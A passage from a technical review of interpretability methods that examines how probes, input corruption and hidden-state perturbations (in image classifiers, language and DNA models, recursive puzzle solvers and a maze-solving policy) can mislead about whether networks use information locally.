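There is less evidence on what registers contribute to the computation. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), Varma, Rufail and colleagues removed features from the registers and compared the network's patch activations with their normal values. Similarity fell by 48%, and by 0.3% when they removed features from high-norm patches instead. But they tested only one layer of the small DINOv2 network, which has no real outliers to compare with. Removing the least active register features also had almost the same effect as removing the most active ones, so the result is little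 evidence of what any particular feature does.

### What a probe can and cannot establish

The tests on high-norm tokens relied heavily on probes. An experiment by neuroscientists shows how easily a probe can succeed. In animal brains, place cells fire mainly at particular locations, border cells near walls, and head-direction cells when the head points a certain way. Many researchers believe these cells underlie an animal's sense of where it is. The neuroscientists asked whether similar units would appear in networks that had never learned to navigate.

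They built a virtual laboratory and moved a simulated agent over a grid of 289 locations, taking 24 views at each. They fed the views to two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, all designed to recognise objects. Then they trained linear probes on the hidden activations to predict the agent's location, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall. They scaled the errors to the size of the area, so a location error of .05 means 5% of the area's width.

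Probes trained on 30% of the locations and tested on the rest had much lower errors than random guesses or a fixed answer such as the centre of the area, even when the networks were untrained and had random weights. Many units also met the standard criteria for place, border or head-direction cells, and such units appeared in untrained networks too.

The experimenters then excluded the units that best met each criterion and retrained the probes on the rest. Errors hardly changed, just as when they excluded the same number at random. Excluding the units with the largest probe weights increased errors more, but the remaining units still carried usable information.

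This is probably because the view itself reveals the location, and even a random network preserves enough of the view for a probe to recover it. Similarly, a probe on a 3D model might read the state of a distant door from the mug's activation even if the model never uses that information. The exclusion test doesn't settle what the networks use either. The experimenters removed units only from the probe's input, so they showed that the spatial information is widely spread, but not whether the networks could do without those units.

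A weak probe result is also hard to interpret. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) used linear probes to predict a picture's average colour from DINOv2 activations. A probe given every patch explained 57% of the variation, and adding the registers raised this to 66%. Drexlin and colleagues take this to mean that the registers make colour easier for a linear probe to read, not that the patches lack it. They also replaced a picture's registers with those from a recoloured version, and a separate network that turns activations back into pictures shifted the colours accordingly. This intervention tests the second network, so it doesn't show that DINOv2 itself uses the colour.

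### The dispute over attention, and when readouts help

Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain a model's output, mainly in language models with a single attention layer. As Brunner and colleagues recount, Jain and Wallace showed that very different weights could leave a model's decision unchanged, and that attention weights agreed only weakly to moderately with gradients. Serrano and Smith found that removing attention weights in the order suggested by gradients changed decisions sooner than removing the largest weights first. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that alternative weights are easy to find but do worse on a simple diagnostic task, which suggests that the learned weights capture something useful. Their reply is a good reason not to dismiss attention maps as arbitrary, but it does not show that a site with a large weight has a large effect, which a claim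 of causal locality requires.

Readouts are still a sensible way to choose where to intervene. A vision transformer with 196 patches and 12 layers has 2,352 patch activations per picture. Patching them one at a time takes 2,352 runs, while a single run yields all the attention maps. Jiang and colleagues used recorded activations from 1,000 pictures to find a handful of candidate neurons before changing them.

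A readout can also show whether a trained network has a locality bias, which matters most for soft biases. In MTU3D's encoder, attention was weighted towards nearby objects, so the failure to find local recovery there is unlikely to mean that training had removed the bias. The gap between attention and recovery needs another explanation.

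## Corrupting the input: which parts a trained network relies on

Input corruption is the simplest way to go beyond readouts, because it requires no access to hidden activations. Researchers have used it on image classifiers, language models, DNA models, robot policies, image generators and the 3D navigation model MTU3D.

### The procedure and its controls

Measuring how reliance varies with distance requires an output that belongs to one position, such as the next word in a text or the activity of one gene. The experimenter removes, shuffles or blurs a region at a known distance from that position, or replaces it with material from another input. The experimenter then averages the change in the output over many inputs and repeats the test at different distances to plot reliance against distance.

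Removing a sentence from the input tests whether the network uses it at all, while shuffling the sentence's words tests only whether the network uses their order.

Any damage to the input may change a network's output, so each effect needs a control. Suppose a language model gives the correct next word a probability of .60, and deleting a 20-word sentence about 100 words back lowers this to .50. If deleting 20 random words at the same distance lowers it to .58, then .08 of the .10 drop is specific to that sentence. The control region has to be the same size because more damage usually has a larger effect.

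This control doesn't separate distance from content. A nearby region may have a larger effect than a distant one only because it contains more useful information. To test distance alone, the experimenter has to move the same content closer or farther away.

An image classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, so there is no obvious position to measure distance from. Experiments on classifiers therefore usually measure how large an intact piece of the picture the network needs.

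### Image classifiers and small pieces of a picture

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, so that each feature depended only on a small square of the picture and the final classification did not depend on where the squares were. With squares 33 pixels wide, about 2% of the area of a 224-pixel picture, the correct label was among the network's top five guesses 87.6% of the time. With squares 17 pixels wide, its accuracy matched that of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012.

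Brendel and Bethge suggested that ordinary networks had improved on older methods mostly through better fine-tuning, without adopting a very different strategy. Their accuracy figures show that small pieces of an image contain enough information for most of the task. This doesn't establish their suggestion, because an ordinary network may still use more than small pieces. To find out whether it does, researchers have to corrupt the images they give to ordinary networks.

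Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, corrupted the input to re-examine the well-known claim that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. In 2019 Geirhos and others had tested networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and convolutional networks tended to choose the class that matched the texture. Burgert and colleagues object that this test forces a choice between two cues. It also spread the texture over both the object and the background, which gave texture an advantage.

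Burgert and colleagues therefore damaged one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid has pieces about 75 pixels wide, which breaks up an object's outline but leaves many of its parts whole. A 6 × 6 grid has pieces about 37 pixels wide and breaks up the parts too, which they call suppressing local shape. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges. They tested 12 networks on 800 pictures from 16 categories, and showed the same pictures to 20 people for a fifth of a second each.

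The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained after shuffling.

| Tested | Type | 3 × 3 pieces | 6 × 6 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | Convolutional | .80 | .22 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | Convolutional | .83 | .28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | Convolutional | .94 | .62 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | Convolutional | .95 | .65 |
| ViT | Transformer | .93 | .64 |
| Swin | Transformer with attention windows | .92 | .71 |
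| DeiT | Transformer | .94 | .73 |
| CLIP ViT | Transformer trained with captions | .96 | .76 |
| People | | .97 | .76 |

A network's answer counted as correct only if the network assigned it a probability above .5. If the top answer is scored regardless of its probability, the values in the last column rise from .28 to .36 for ResNet-50 with basic training and from .65 to .75 for ConvNeXtV2.

ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, but 28% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. But by their measures, the shuffle left 18% of the shape, while a filter nearly identical to the one tested left 52% of the texture. Comparing different networks under the same shuffle avoids this difference in the strength of the damage.

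The transformers lost less accuracy than most of the convolutional networks, but much of the gap came from differences in training. With a modern training recipe, ResNet-50 rose from .28 to .62, close to the plain vision transformer's .64. That transformer's attention layers have no built-in preference for short distances, yet it depended on local shape about as much as a convolutional network did. Swin, which restricts attention to windows, lost less accuracy than the plain transformer. These results provide no evidence that a hard locality bias increases reliance on local features.

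These results don't rule out an effect of architecture either. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet stayed at .22 and .24, and the transformers had more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

The 6 × 6 shuffle would damage the input even to Brendel and Bethge's classifier, because fewer than 3% of all 33-pixel squares lie entirely within one 37-pixel piece, compared with about 44% that remain intact with the 3 × 3 grid. A large drop after the 6 × 6 shuffle therefore doesn't show that a network combines information from distant parts of the picture. The scores of ResNet-50 with basic training fit a network that relies mostly on features a few dozen pixels wide. Although it could combine information from the whole picture, it kept 83% of its accuracy when the nine large pieces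 were out of place. This result may understate how much it needs the wider arrangement, because most of the test pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence.

Burgert and colleagues also trained the same architecture with the same basic recipe on different kinds of pictures, and found that reliance on local shape varied with the data. Shuffling hurt performance less on medical and aerial images than on everyday photographs. The medical networks relied more on colour, and the aerial ones on texture. Within ImageNet, the classes that depended least on local shape included corn, guacamole and stone walls, which are easy to recognise from a repeating surface.

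### How much earlier text a language model uses

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, shuffled, replaced or dropped earlier words in the input to a recurrent language model and measured the increase in perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the actual next word. A recurrent model reads one word at a time and updates a running memory, so there is no fixed limit on how far back it can use information.

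On average, the model used about 200 words of context. Changing the order of words within the most recent sentence made its predictions much worse, but reordering words more than about 50 words back made no difference. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that the model represents distant context as a rough topic. A single number for the model's range would have hidden this difference between content and order.

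These figures do not apply to current models. In DeLise and Cromelin's memory tests, the best models recovered a specific code from text just outside a 512-position memory, which requires more than a general sense of the topic.

### DNA models with a very wide window

Models that predict gene activity from DNA offer an unusually good test, because biologists can alter the same DNA in living cells and compare the results. A cell starts copying a gene at a stretch of DNA called the promoter. Other stretches, called enhancers, can increase the gene's activity from tens of thousands of bases (DNA letters) away.

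Enformer (2021) reads about 196,000 bases, and its attention layers can connect distant positions directly. The paper that introduced it, *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions*, examined attention weights and gradients for several genes. Both highlighted enhancers more than 20,000 bases away, which suggested that the model was using them.

In *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023) tested this by masking everything outside a central window. With only the 1,001 bases around the start of each gene, or 0.5% of the input, Enformer explained about two-thirds as much of the variation in gene activity as it did with the full input. Widening the window to about 40,000 bases helped substantially, but the outermost two-thirds of the input contributed only about 1%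 of the total. For each window size, they refitted the step that converts Enformer's outputs into activity in human tissues, so the test measures how much useful information remained rather than how much the raw outputs changed.

Some of this reliance on nearby DNA is justified, because most known strong regulators are close to their genes. But the outermost two-thirds of the window contains about a quarter of experimentally confirmed enhancers.

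In a second experiment, Karollus and colleagues compared the enhancer effects Enformer predicts with those measured in cells. For each of 522 confirmed enhancers, they shuffled the 2,000 bases around its centre 25 times and averaged the change in Enformer's prediction. The median change was about 4%, compared with a median change in gene activity of about 20% when biologists suppressed the same enhancers in cells. Enformer underestimated the effects of distant enhancers the most.

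They also moved confirmed enhancers without changing their content. The median predicted effect was 16% at 3,000 bases from the gene, 10% at 10,000 and about 1% at the edge of the window, so distance alone reduced an enhancer's effect on the prediction. Enformer applied roughly the same decline to every enhancer, whereas in cells the effect of distance varies much more.

The attention weights and gradients had identified real enhancers, but they did not show how little the prediction depended on those enhancers. Enformer's wide window also does not explain most of its advantage over its predecessor, Basenji2, which has a window of about 40,000 bases. Enformer was still clearly more accurate when Karollus and colleagues limited it to a window of that size.

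They suspect the training data caused the model to rely on nearby DNA. Stretches of DNA that look like enhancers are equally common at every distance from a gene, but those that actually affect the gene become rarer farther away. A model that can't tell which ones affect the gene can therefore predict better by giving distant ones less weight.

Newer models use more distant DNA, though still not enough. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind model that reads a million bases. Its performance declined steadily as the input got shorter. It was better than an earlier model, Borzoi, at linking genes to enhancers more than 10,000 bases away, but both models underestimated the effects of very distant enhancers.

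The benefit of a wider input depends on the task. *DeepVRegulome* (2025) found that AlphaGenome predicted how DNA variants affect the binding of regulatory proteins significantly better with a million bases of input than with 16,000. But *GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models* reports that a combination of two models limited to 10,000 bases outperformed AlphaGenome at identifying disease-causing variants.

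Tentative evidence also suggests that AlphaGenome's predicted effects shrink too steeply with distance. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026), a single-author preprint without peer review, compares the spread of predicted variant effects with the spread measured in the laboratory. Near promoters, the predicted spread was typically 2.3 times the measured one. For five elements at least 10,000 bases from their genes, it was typically a tenth of the measured one. However, the laboratory tests attached each element to a test gene, so the measurements may overstate its effect on its own, more distant gene.

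### What a corruption test can miss

Enformer shows that a network with a wide input window may still make little use of distant information, but the experiments don't show where in the network that information is lost. Early layers may not detect a distant enhancer, attention may not carry the information to the gene's position, or later layers may not use it once it arrives. All three would produce the same weak effect on the output. Activation patching at the enhancer's position, layer by layer, can distinguish these cases if the experimenter measures the change both at the gene's position and in the final prediction.

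Redundancy can hide a region's importance, just as it can when researchers disturb hidden activations. Suppose blanking out a dog's ears or its muzzle has no effect on a classifier, but blanking out both lowers the probability of "dog" from .90 to .20. The remedy is to damage regions together as well as separately and calculate

joint excess = effect of damaging both − effect of damaging A − effect of damaging B

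Here the joint excess is .70 − 0 − 0 = .70, which shows that each region can substitute for the other. If the classifier needed both regions, damaging either one or both would cause a drop of .70, so the joint excess would be .70 − .70 − .70 = −.70. A picture cut into 36 pieces has 630 pairs, so enlarging the damaged region step by step is often more practical than testing every pair.

Shuffling a single enhancer in Enformer's input might have little effect because other distant enhancers carry similar information. Masking the outermost two-thirds of the input removed all of those enhancers at once, and the predictions still lost little accuracy. Redundancy among distant enhancers is therefore unlikely to explain the weak effects, although DNA near the promoter could still carry some of the same information.

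Damage can also change the output simply because the input no longer looks like anything in the training data. Shuffling the pieces of a picture, for example, creates artificial edges between them. Burgert and colleagues checked that their shuffle preserved texture, but they capped the texture measures at 1, so the check could not detect texture that these edges added. They also point out that some training methods damage pictures in similar ways. The networks with modern training may therefore have done better partly because they had learned to handle it.

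*Iterative improvement of deep learning models using synthetic regulatory genomics* (2025) shows that the surrounding DNA can change how strongly an enhancer's predicted effect depends on its distance from the gene. The experimenters inserted 74 candidate enhancers at different distances from their genes in Enformer's input. When they filled the surroundings with a shuffled version of the local DNA, the predicted effect always fell steeply with distance. When they used random DNA with the composition of a particular artificial sequence, distance made little or no difference for many of the same enhancers. The two backgrounds gave different results only at sites where G and C made up at least 47% of the local DNA.

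A distance curve from one artificial background may therefore reveal little about how the model handles real DNA. To guard against this, experimenters can corrupt the input in several ways and trust only the results that hold for all of them. They can also draw replacements from real inputs, which usually creates fewer oddities than using blanks or noise.

Another check is to train separate networks on the damaged inputs, so that each is tested on the kind of input it was trained on. Avsec and colleagues did this with shortened DNA. The model trained on a million bases often did about as well on short inputs as models trained at those lengths, so its decline there probably came mostly from missing information. But a separately trained network may use its input differently, so this check shows whether the missing DNA was useful for the task but doesn't show how the original network used it.

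## Perturbing hidden states in recursive puzzle solvers

Tracing a region's influence through hidden activations requires disturbing the activations themselves. Miyanishi and Morimura did this in small networks that solve mazes, Sudokus and ARC-AGI puzzles. Puzzles are useful here because their rules determine which cells belong together. Miyanishi and Morimura also use the results as their main evidence for linking causal locality to recursion, the repeated use of a small module.

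### Two networks that reuse small modules

The networks are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Each keeps two hidden states, called low-level and high-level, and updates them in turn:

new low-level state = f_L(low-level state, high-level state + puzzle)

new high-level state = f_H(high-level state, new low-level state)

Here f_L and f_H are small transformer modules. HRM has a separate module for each level, while TRM uses one module for both, so any difference between TRM's levels must come from the module's inputs. Both networks add the puzzle again at every low-level update and read the answer from the high-level state.

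HRM's schedule has two phases with two low-level updates each. TRM's has three phases, each with four low-level updates for mazes and ARC-AGI or six for Sudoku, so one pass through the Sudoku schedule has 18. Each network repeats its whole schedule for several reasoning steps.

The high-level and low-level states both hold one activation for every cell, so nothing in their format makes the high-level state coarser. But their names suggest that the high-level state plans globally and the low-level state works out local details. Miyanishi and Morimura treat this division of labour as a hypothesis and test it by measuring how far a disturbance in each state spreads.

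Both networks are tiny by current standards. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) lists HRM at 27 million parameters, with published accuracies of 55.0% on very hard Sudokus and 74.5% on mazes. TRM reached 87.4% on the Sudokus and 85.3% on the mazes with 5 to 7 million parameters. The 87.4% comes from a version of TRM that replaces attention with learned weights between cells, which stay the same for every puzzle. The version with attention reached 74.7% on the Sudokus.

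Neither design limits which cells can exchange information, through attention windows or otherwise, so neither has a hard locality bias. The position encoding may give the attention layers the offsets between cells, which would count as a soft bias here. These networks can therefore help test whether causal locality requires a hard bias, but not whether it requires any locality bias.

### Adding noise to one cell

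To choose where in the computation to intervene, Miyanishi and Morimura first tracked how much the hidden states changed from step to step. In mazes, most of the change came at the first step. In Sudoku it was spread over several steps, and in ARC-AGI the amount of change never dropped sharply. When they decoded the states after the first step, much of the solution was already recognisable. They therefore concentrated on this early period and disturbed the states in the last phase of the schedule.

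To calculate the near fraction, they added random noise to one cell's activation in one of the two states and compared the run with an undisturbed one. They repeated this for different cells and averaged the results, excluding cases where the noise changed nothing.

The neighbourhoods are again one step along the solution path in mazes, the 3 × 3 box in Sudoku and the connected object in ARC-AGI. Miyanishi and Morimura used only ARC-AGI examples with 2 to 15 objects, each of a single colour.

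The baseline for mazes is .026, or three cells out of about 115. This fits a sum over the solution path alone, since three of the 900 cells in a 30 × 30 maze would give .003. The score therefore leaves out any effect on dead ends and walls, although the network needs information about them to find the path.

The amount of noise matters too. For mazes and Sudoku, Miyanishi and Morimura scaled it so that accuracy at a disturbed test position fell by roughly 30%, a fall they call the self-drop. For ARC-AGI, they used noise about as strong as the activation. They set both levels without using the near fraction, so they did not tune the noise to produce a local result.

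The self-drop also helps identify misleading distance curves. Suppose noise in one state lowers accuracy by .30 at its own cell and by .03 ten cells away, so the distant effect is 10% of the effect at the source. Noise in another state lowers accuracy by .02 at its own cell and by .015 ten cells away, or 75% of the effect at the source. The second curve suggests a much broader influence, but that noise has little effect anywhere. Miyanishi and Morimura therefore treat a self-drop below .1 as a sign that the signal is too diluted for its relative spread to mean much.

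### What the near fractions show

Noise in the high-level state gave a near fraction above the baseline in all six combinations of network and puzzle.

| Network | Puzzle | Examples | Baseline | High-level near fraction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Mazes | 50 | .026 | .373 | .361 to .384 |
| HRM | Sudoku | 30 | .111 | .374 | .370 to .377 |
| HRM | ARC-AGI | 30 | .384 | .619 | .564 to .677 |
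| TRM | Mazes | 50 | .026 | .580 | .567 to .594 |
| TRM | Sudoku | 30 | .111 | .193 | .190 to .196 |
| TRM | ARC-AGI | 30 | .314 | .754 | .697 to .805 |

The high-level score was at least as high as the low-level score for every combination of model and puzzle, the opposite of what the names suggest. The gap was largest for TRM on mazes, where adding noise to the low-level state gave a score of only .032, close to the baseline. The low-level score for TRM on Sudoku was .154. For HRM on Sudoku, the low-level score of .371 and the high-level score of .374 were tied, since their intervals overlap.

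Miyanishi and Morimura report the strongest concentration in TRM. This is true for mazes and ARC-AGI, but on Sudoku HRM's score was almost twice TRM's. The version of TRM they tested may explain this. According to *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026), the standard checkpoint (the saved weights of a trained network) uses attention for mazes and ARC-AGI but not for Sudoku. Miyanishi and Morimura don't say which version they tested on Sudoku.

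They also tracked the effects of noise in the high-level state into later cycles. For TRM on mazes, the near fraction dropped from .580 to .039, barely above the baseline. It dropped from .754 to .434 for TRM on ARC-AGI and from .374 to .338 for HRM on Sudoku. They interpret these drops as a handoff, in which the high-level state writes local summaries and later cycles spread them across the puzzle.

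The large drop in TRM's mazes plausibly occurs because much of the influence between two high-level updates passes through low-level updates, which scattered noise along the path almost regardless of distance. The earlier calculations predict this dilution when mixing steps follow one another. Repeating a module can therefore remove locality as well as preserve it.

TRM on Sudoku is an exception, with a slightly higher near fraction across cycles (.210) than within one (.193). Miyanishi and Morimura warn that several of this network's cross-cycle measurements are diffuse or limited by noise, so the small rise may mean nothing.

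### Gradients put the levels in a different order

Miyanishi and Morimura also calculated Jacobians for the same updates. For each receiving cell, they took the share of its total sensitivity that came from the same cell in the earlier state. This share measures only how much each cell depends on itself, so it doesn't distinguish nearby cells from distant ones.

| Network | Puzzle | Own share, low-level | Own share, high-level |
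|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Mazes | .331 | .225 |
| HRM | Sudoku | .289 | .205 |
| HRM | ARC-AGI | .541 | .537 |
| TRM | Mazes | .576 | .701 |
| TRM | Sudoku | .372 | .368 |
| TRM | ARC-AGI | .632 | .681 |

In HRM, the Jacobians showed that the low-level update was more local than the high-level one on mazes and Sudoku, but in the noise test the high-level state was at least as local as the low-level state. In TRM, the Jacobians matched the noise test on mazes and ARC-AGI and showed that the two levels were equally local on Sudoku.

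The two methods' results differ most for TRM's low-level state in mazes. The Jacobian showed that 58% of a cell's sensitivity was to its own earlier activation, but in the noise test, the cell where noise was added and its two neighbours together received 3% of the movement.

A short calculation helps to narrow down the cause. To summarise how one cell's activation responds to another's, the Jacobian measure squares all the derivatives between them, adds them up and takes the square root. If the network responds linearly, random noise moves the receiving cell by a typical distance of

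typical movement = noise level × Jacobian measure

With very small noise, the two methods should therefore give nearly the same results about which cells respond to which. They don't, so probably either the noise was large enough to take the network well outside its linear range, or the two analyses covered different parts of the computation.

The two measures also divide by different totals. The Jacobian share measures where a cell's sensitivity comes from, while the near fraction measures where a disturbance goes. A few cells that respond strongly to everything would make the two measures differ, but the pattern would have to be extreme to explain the gap between .58 and .03. Repeating the noise test at increasing noise levels, starting near zero, would show where the results begin to diverge.

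A third method also fails to confirm the order from the noise test. Miyanishi and Morimura trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features chosen from 2,048. They removed features one at a time and recorded where the output changed. On mazes, more of HRM's low-level features than its high-level features had local effects. On Sudoku and ARC-AGI, the two levels were mostly balanced. Across positions, the correlation between this kind of locality and Jacobian locality was almost zero in some networks and at most about .5 in others.

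The claim that high-level writes are more local therefore depends on the noise test. Miyanishi and Morimura give that test priority because it makes a finite change and records what happens, which is a good reason to prefer it to a gradient. But the test can still produce artefacts of its own, and the clearest sign of one is in the Sudoku results.

### A discrepancy in the Sudoku results

An appendix to the study breaks the Sudoku effects down by the rule that links each pair of cells. Of the 80 other cells in the grid, eight share a given cell's box, six more share its row, six more share its column, and 60 share none of these. If the effects did not depend on the rules, these groups' shares would be .100, .075, .075 and .750.

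The disturbances were close to these values for both networks. This is surprising, because solving a Sudoku depends on the links between cells that share a row, column or box. A network that spread the effects evenly over only the 20 linked cells would put .40 of them in the box and .30 each in the row and the column.

The finding in the appendix that the box received no special share also seems to contradict the main result, in which HRM's near fraction for the box was .374 against a baseline of .111. The appendix excludes the disturbed cell, which the main analysis includes, so both results can be true if most of the difference comes from that cell.

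Let s be the share of the movement that stays at the disturbed cell, and suppose the rest spreads without regard to distance. The near fraction is then

near fraction = s + (1 − s) × .100

Setting this equal to .374 gives s = .30. If about 30% of the movement stayed at the source, HRM would score .374 without any preference for the rest of the box. For TRM on Sudoku, about 10% staying at the source would be enough to produce its score without such a preference.

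Miyanishi and Morimura do not report this inference, but it fits their formula, which makes no exception for the source. The Jacobians give HRM's Sudoku cells an own share of .205 to .289, not far from .30. The fit is worse for TRM, whose own share of about .37 is much higher than the .10 needed.

The noise was scaled to a self-drop of about 30%, which is similar to the self-share. This similarity does not support the explanation, because the self-drop is a loss of accuracy at the disturbed cell, while the self-share is a fraction of the total movement of activations.

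The appendix may also have measured a different kind of effect. It describes its entries only as the average impact on each cell, which could mean a change in activation or a loss of accuracy, since other parts of the same experiment report both. If it means lost accuracy, the two analyses could differ even without a large self-share. They also weight cells differently. The near fraction is calculated for each disturbed cell and then averaged, so every cell counts equally, while the appendix pools the effects, so cells with large effects count more.

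Miyanishi and Morimura do not discuss the gap between these two results and focus instead on the contrast with the Jacobians, which did reflect the rules of Sudoku. In HRM's low-level update, about 25% of the sensitivity between different cells ran along columns, more than three times the baseline. They conclude that the network's knowledge of the rules is a collective property that single disturbances don't reveal. That may be right, but the noise level is a simpler explanation, because a large random change could hide a pattern that a small one would show.

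In mazes, too, the near fraction could come mostly from the disturbed cell's effect on itself. On a path of 115 cells, a self-share of 36% would produce HRM's near fraction of .373, and one of 57% would produce TRM's .580, even if the two adjacent cells received no more than distant ones. Miyanishi and Morimura describe HRM's map of high-level effects as strongly diagonal, meaning that the effects fall mainly on the disturbed cell or very close to it.

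Anyone with the code could test this explanation by excluding the source cell from the numerator, the denominator and the baseline. If the Sudoku score then falls to about .10, the original result shows that a disturbance persists where it starts, which we should expect in any network with strong residual connections. It would not show that a cell influences its neighbours more than distant cells, which is what matters for whether the networks use information locally.

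### How a disturbance can mislead

Random noise creates a related problem because the residual connection can carry it forward along directions in the activation that no later computation uses. In the extreme case, all the noise stays in the source cell and no other cell changes, so the near fraction is 1.00 even though the network has not used the disturbed information.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies interventions that push activations outside their normal range. It shows how easily this happens even when an intervention only combines values from normal activations. Suppose a network's activations consist of two numbers and always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both within this range. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0,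 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

They then measured the effect for three common methods, which add an average difference between two conditions, rebuild activations with a sparse autoencoder, or swap a learned part of the activation between runs. In all three, the altered activations differed from normal ones more than normal ones differ from each other. They did not conclude that the methods are invalid, because an abnormal activation can be harmless if the abnormal part lies in a direction that later layers ignore. An abnormal activation is harmful when it triggers a pathway the network never uses in ordinary runs. The output may then appear to confirm the experimenter's hypothesis for the wrong reason.

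Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. Noise that later layers ignore doesn't undermine a claim about the network's answer, but it can distort a near fraction, which counts every change in the activation, including changes that nothing depends on.

The noise in the puzzle experiments is likely to be abnormal in this sense, especially in ARC-AGI. Random noise is almost perpendicular to an activation of 512 numbers, so adding equally strong noise makes the activation about 1.4 times as long as normal. Using the same cell's activation from a different puzzle would avoid this, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for patching in general. Even then, the combination can be abnormal, because an activation for the digit 7 from another Sudoku may end up in a row that already contains a 7.

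Measuring how the noise changes the predicted digits or path cells, as well as the activations, would show whether the network uses the altered activations. An untrained copy of the network would be a useful control, because its near fraction would show how much persistence the architecture produces before any learning.

Perturbation experiments can also make an important site look unimportant. Redundancy can cause this, as it can with damaged inputs, because a Sudoku digit may follow from both its row and its column. A network may also repair the damage. HRM and TRM add the puzzle again at every low-level update, so if noise erases a given digit from a hidden activation, the next update can restore it from the input. An effect measured several updates later may then be small even though the network had been using that cell. To detect repair, the experimenter can record the effect after every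 update or reapply the noise each time.

A disturbance can also change the whole solution at once. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) describes HRM as settling into stable states that need not be correct solutions. Varying the training data, the inputs and the saved model helped HRM escape the wrong states and raised its accuracy from 54.5% to 96.9%. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* ran TRM 100 times on each Sudoku with added noise and kept the answer that the network rated highest, which raised accuracy from 87.3% to 98.75%.

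If noise at one cell moves a network from one stable state to another, digits may change all over the grid. The near fraction would then be low even if the cell doesn't normally send information that widely. Such jumps should become more common as the noise gets stronger, which is another reason to test several noise levels. It would also help to analyse runs where the final answer changed separately from those where it didn't.

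The choice of neighbourhood can also hide a pattern in puzzles other than Sudoku. Miyanishi and Morimura point out that ARC-AGI puzzles may require changes across the borders of objects. In mazes, two cells on opposite sides of a wall may be adjacent on the grid but 40 steps apart along the path. A network that combined cells by their grid distance would seem non-local if distance were measured along the path. Plotting the effect of a perturbation against both distances would show which of them, if either, the effect depends on.

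### One trained network for each result

Miyanishi and Morimura analysed released checkpoints and did not train networks to equal accuracy. Their intervals describe variation between puzzles, not between training runs, so results from a second HRM trained in the same way might fall well outside them. HRM and TRM also differ in size, schedule and accuracy, as well as in whether the two levels share a module. For ARC-AGI, HRM was tested on ARC-AGI-2 and TRM on ARC-AGI-1. TRM's higher scores in mazes and ARC-AGI therefore can't be attributed to its shared module.

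*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) shows how much training details can matter. It found a fault in TRM's maze training code, which rotates and reflects each maze together with its solution to get more examples. Many mazes have several shortest paths, and the original program always chose among them by the same rule. After a rotation, the path often breaks that rule. TRM reached 84.6% without the extra mazes, 11.7% with them, and 94.5% once their paths were recalculated by the original rule. A network trained on the corrected examples might spread information differently from the one that produced the near fraction of .580.

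The focus on early steps is another limitation. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* found that HRM's errors usually stay high for many steps and then suddenly fall. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, a separate study that also used interventions and probes, instead describes iterative refinement inside HRM. If the sudden drop is typical of hard Sudokus, a measurement at an early step may miss the moment when the network combines the clues that settle the answer.

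The study also doesn't include a version of HRM or TRM without recursion, so it can't show that recursion produced the scores. Comparing them with MTU3D doesn't settle this, because MTU3D differs in task, training and architecture. Its baseline also counts only pairs of different objects, whereas the puzzle scores include the disturbed cell.

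## Interventions in game-playing networks and image transformers

HRM and TRM have no hard locality bias, so we can't use them to learn how such a bias changes the effects of an intervention. Convolutional networks do have this bias, and researchers have intervened in some that play grid games. They have also intervened in transformers that play chess, count objects or answer questions about photographs.

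### A convolutional network in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards cheese. It has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

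About halfway through the network, the hidden state has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Eleven channels have high values where the cheese is. When Mini and colleagues raised one of the 32,768 activations, chosen from these eleven channels, the mouse often went towards the corresponding place in the maze.

To measure this in mazes without cheese, they calculated the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the shortest path to each square. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was .647 when they edited one channel and .695 when they edited all eleven. At .65 per step, the mouse has only about a 1% chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong move, though it may still arrive by a detour. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

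Mini and colleagues also replaced the eleven channels' values with those from another maze. They checked the most likely move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate. This move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

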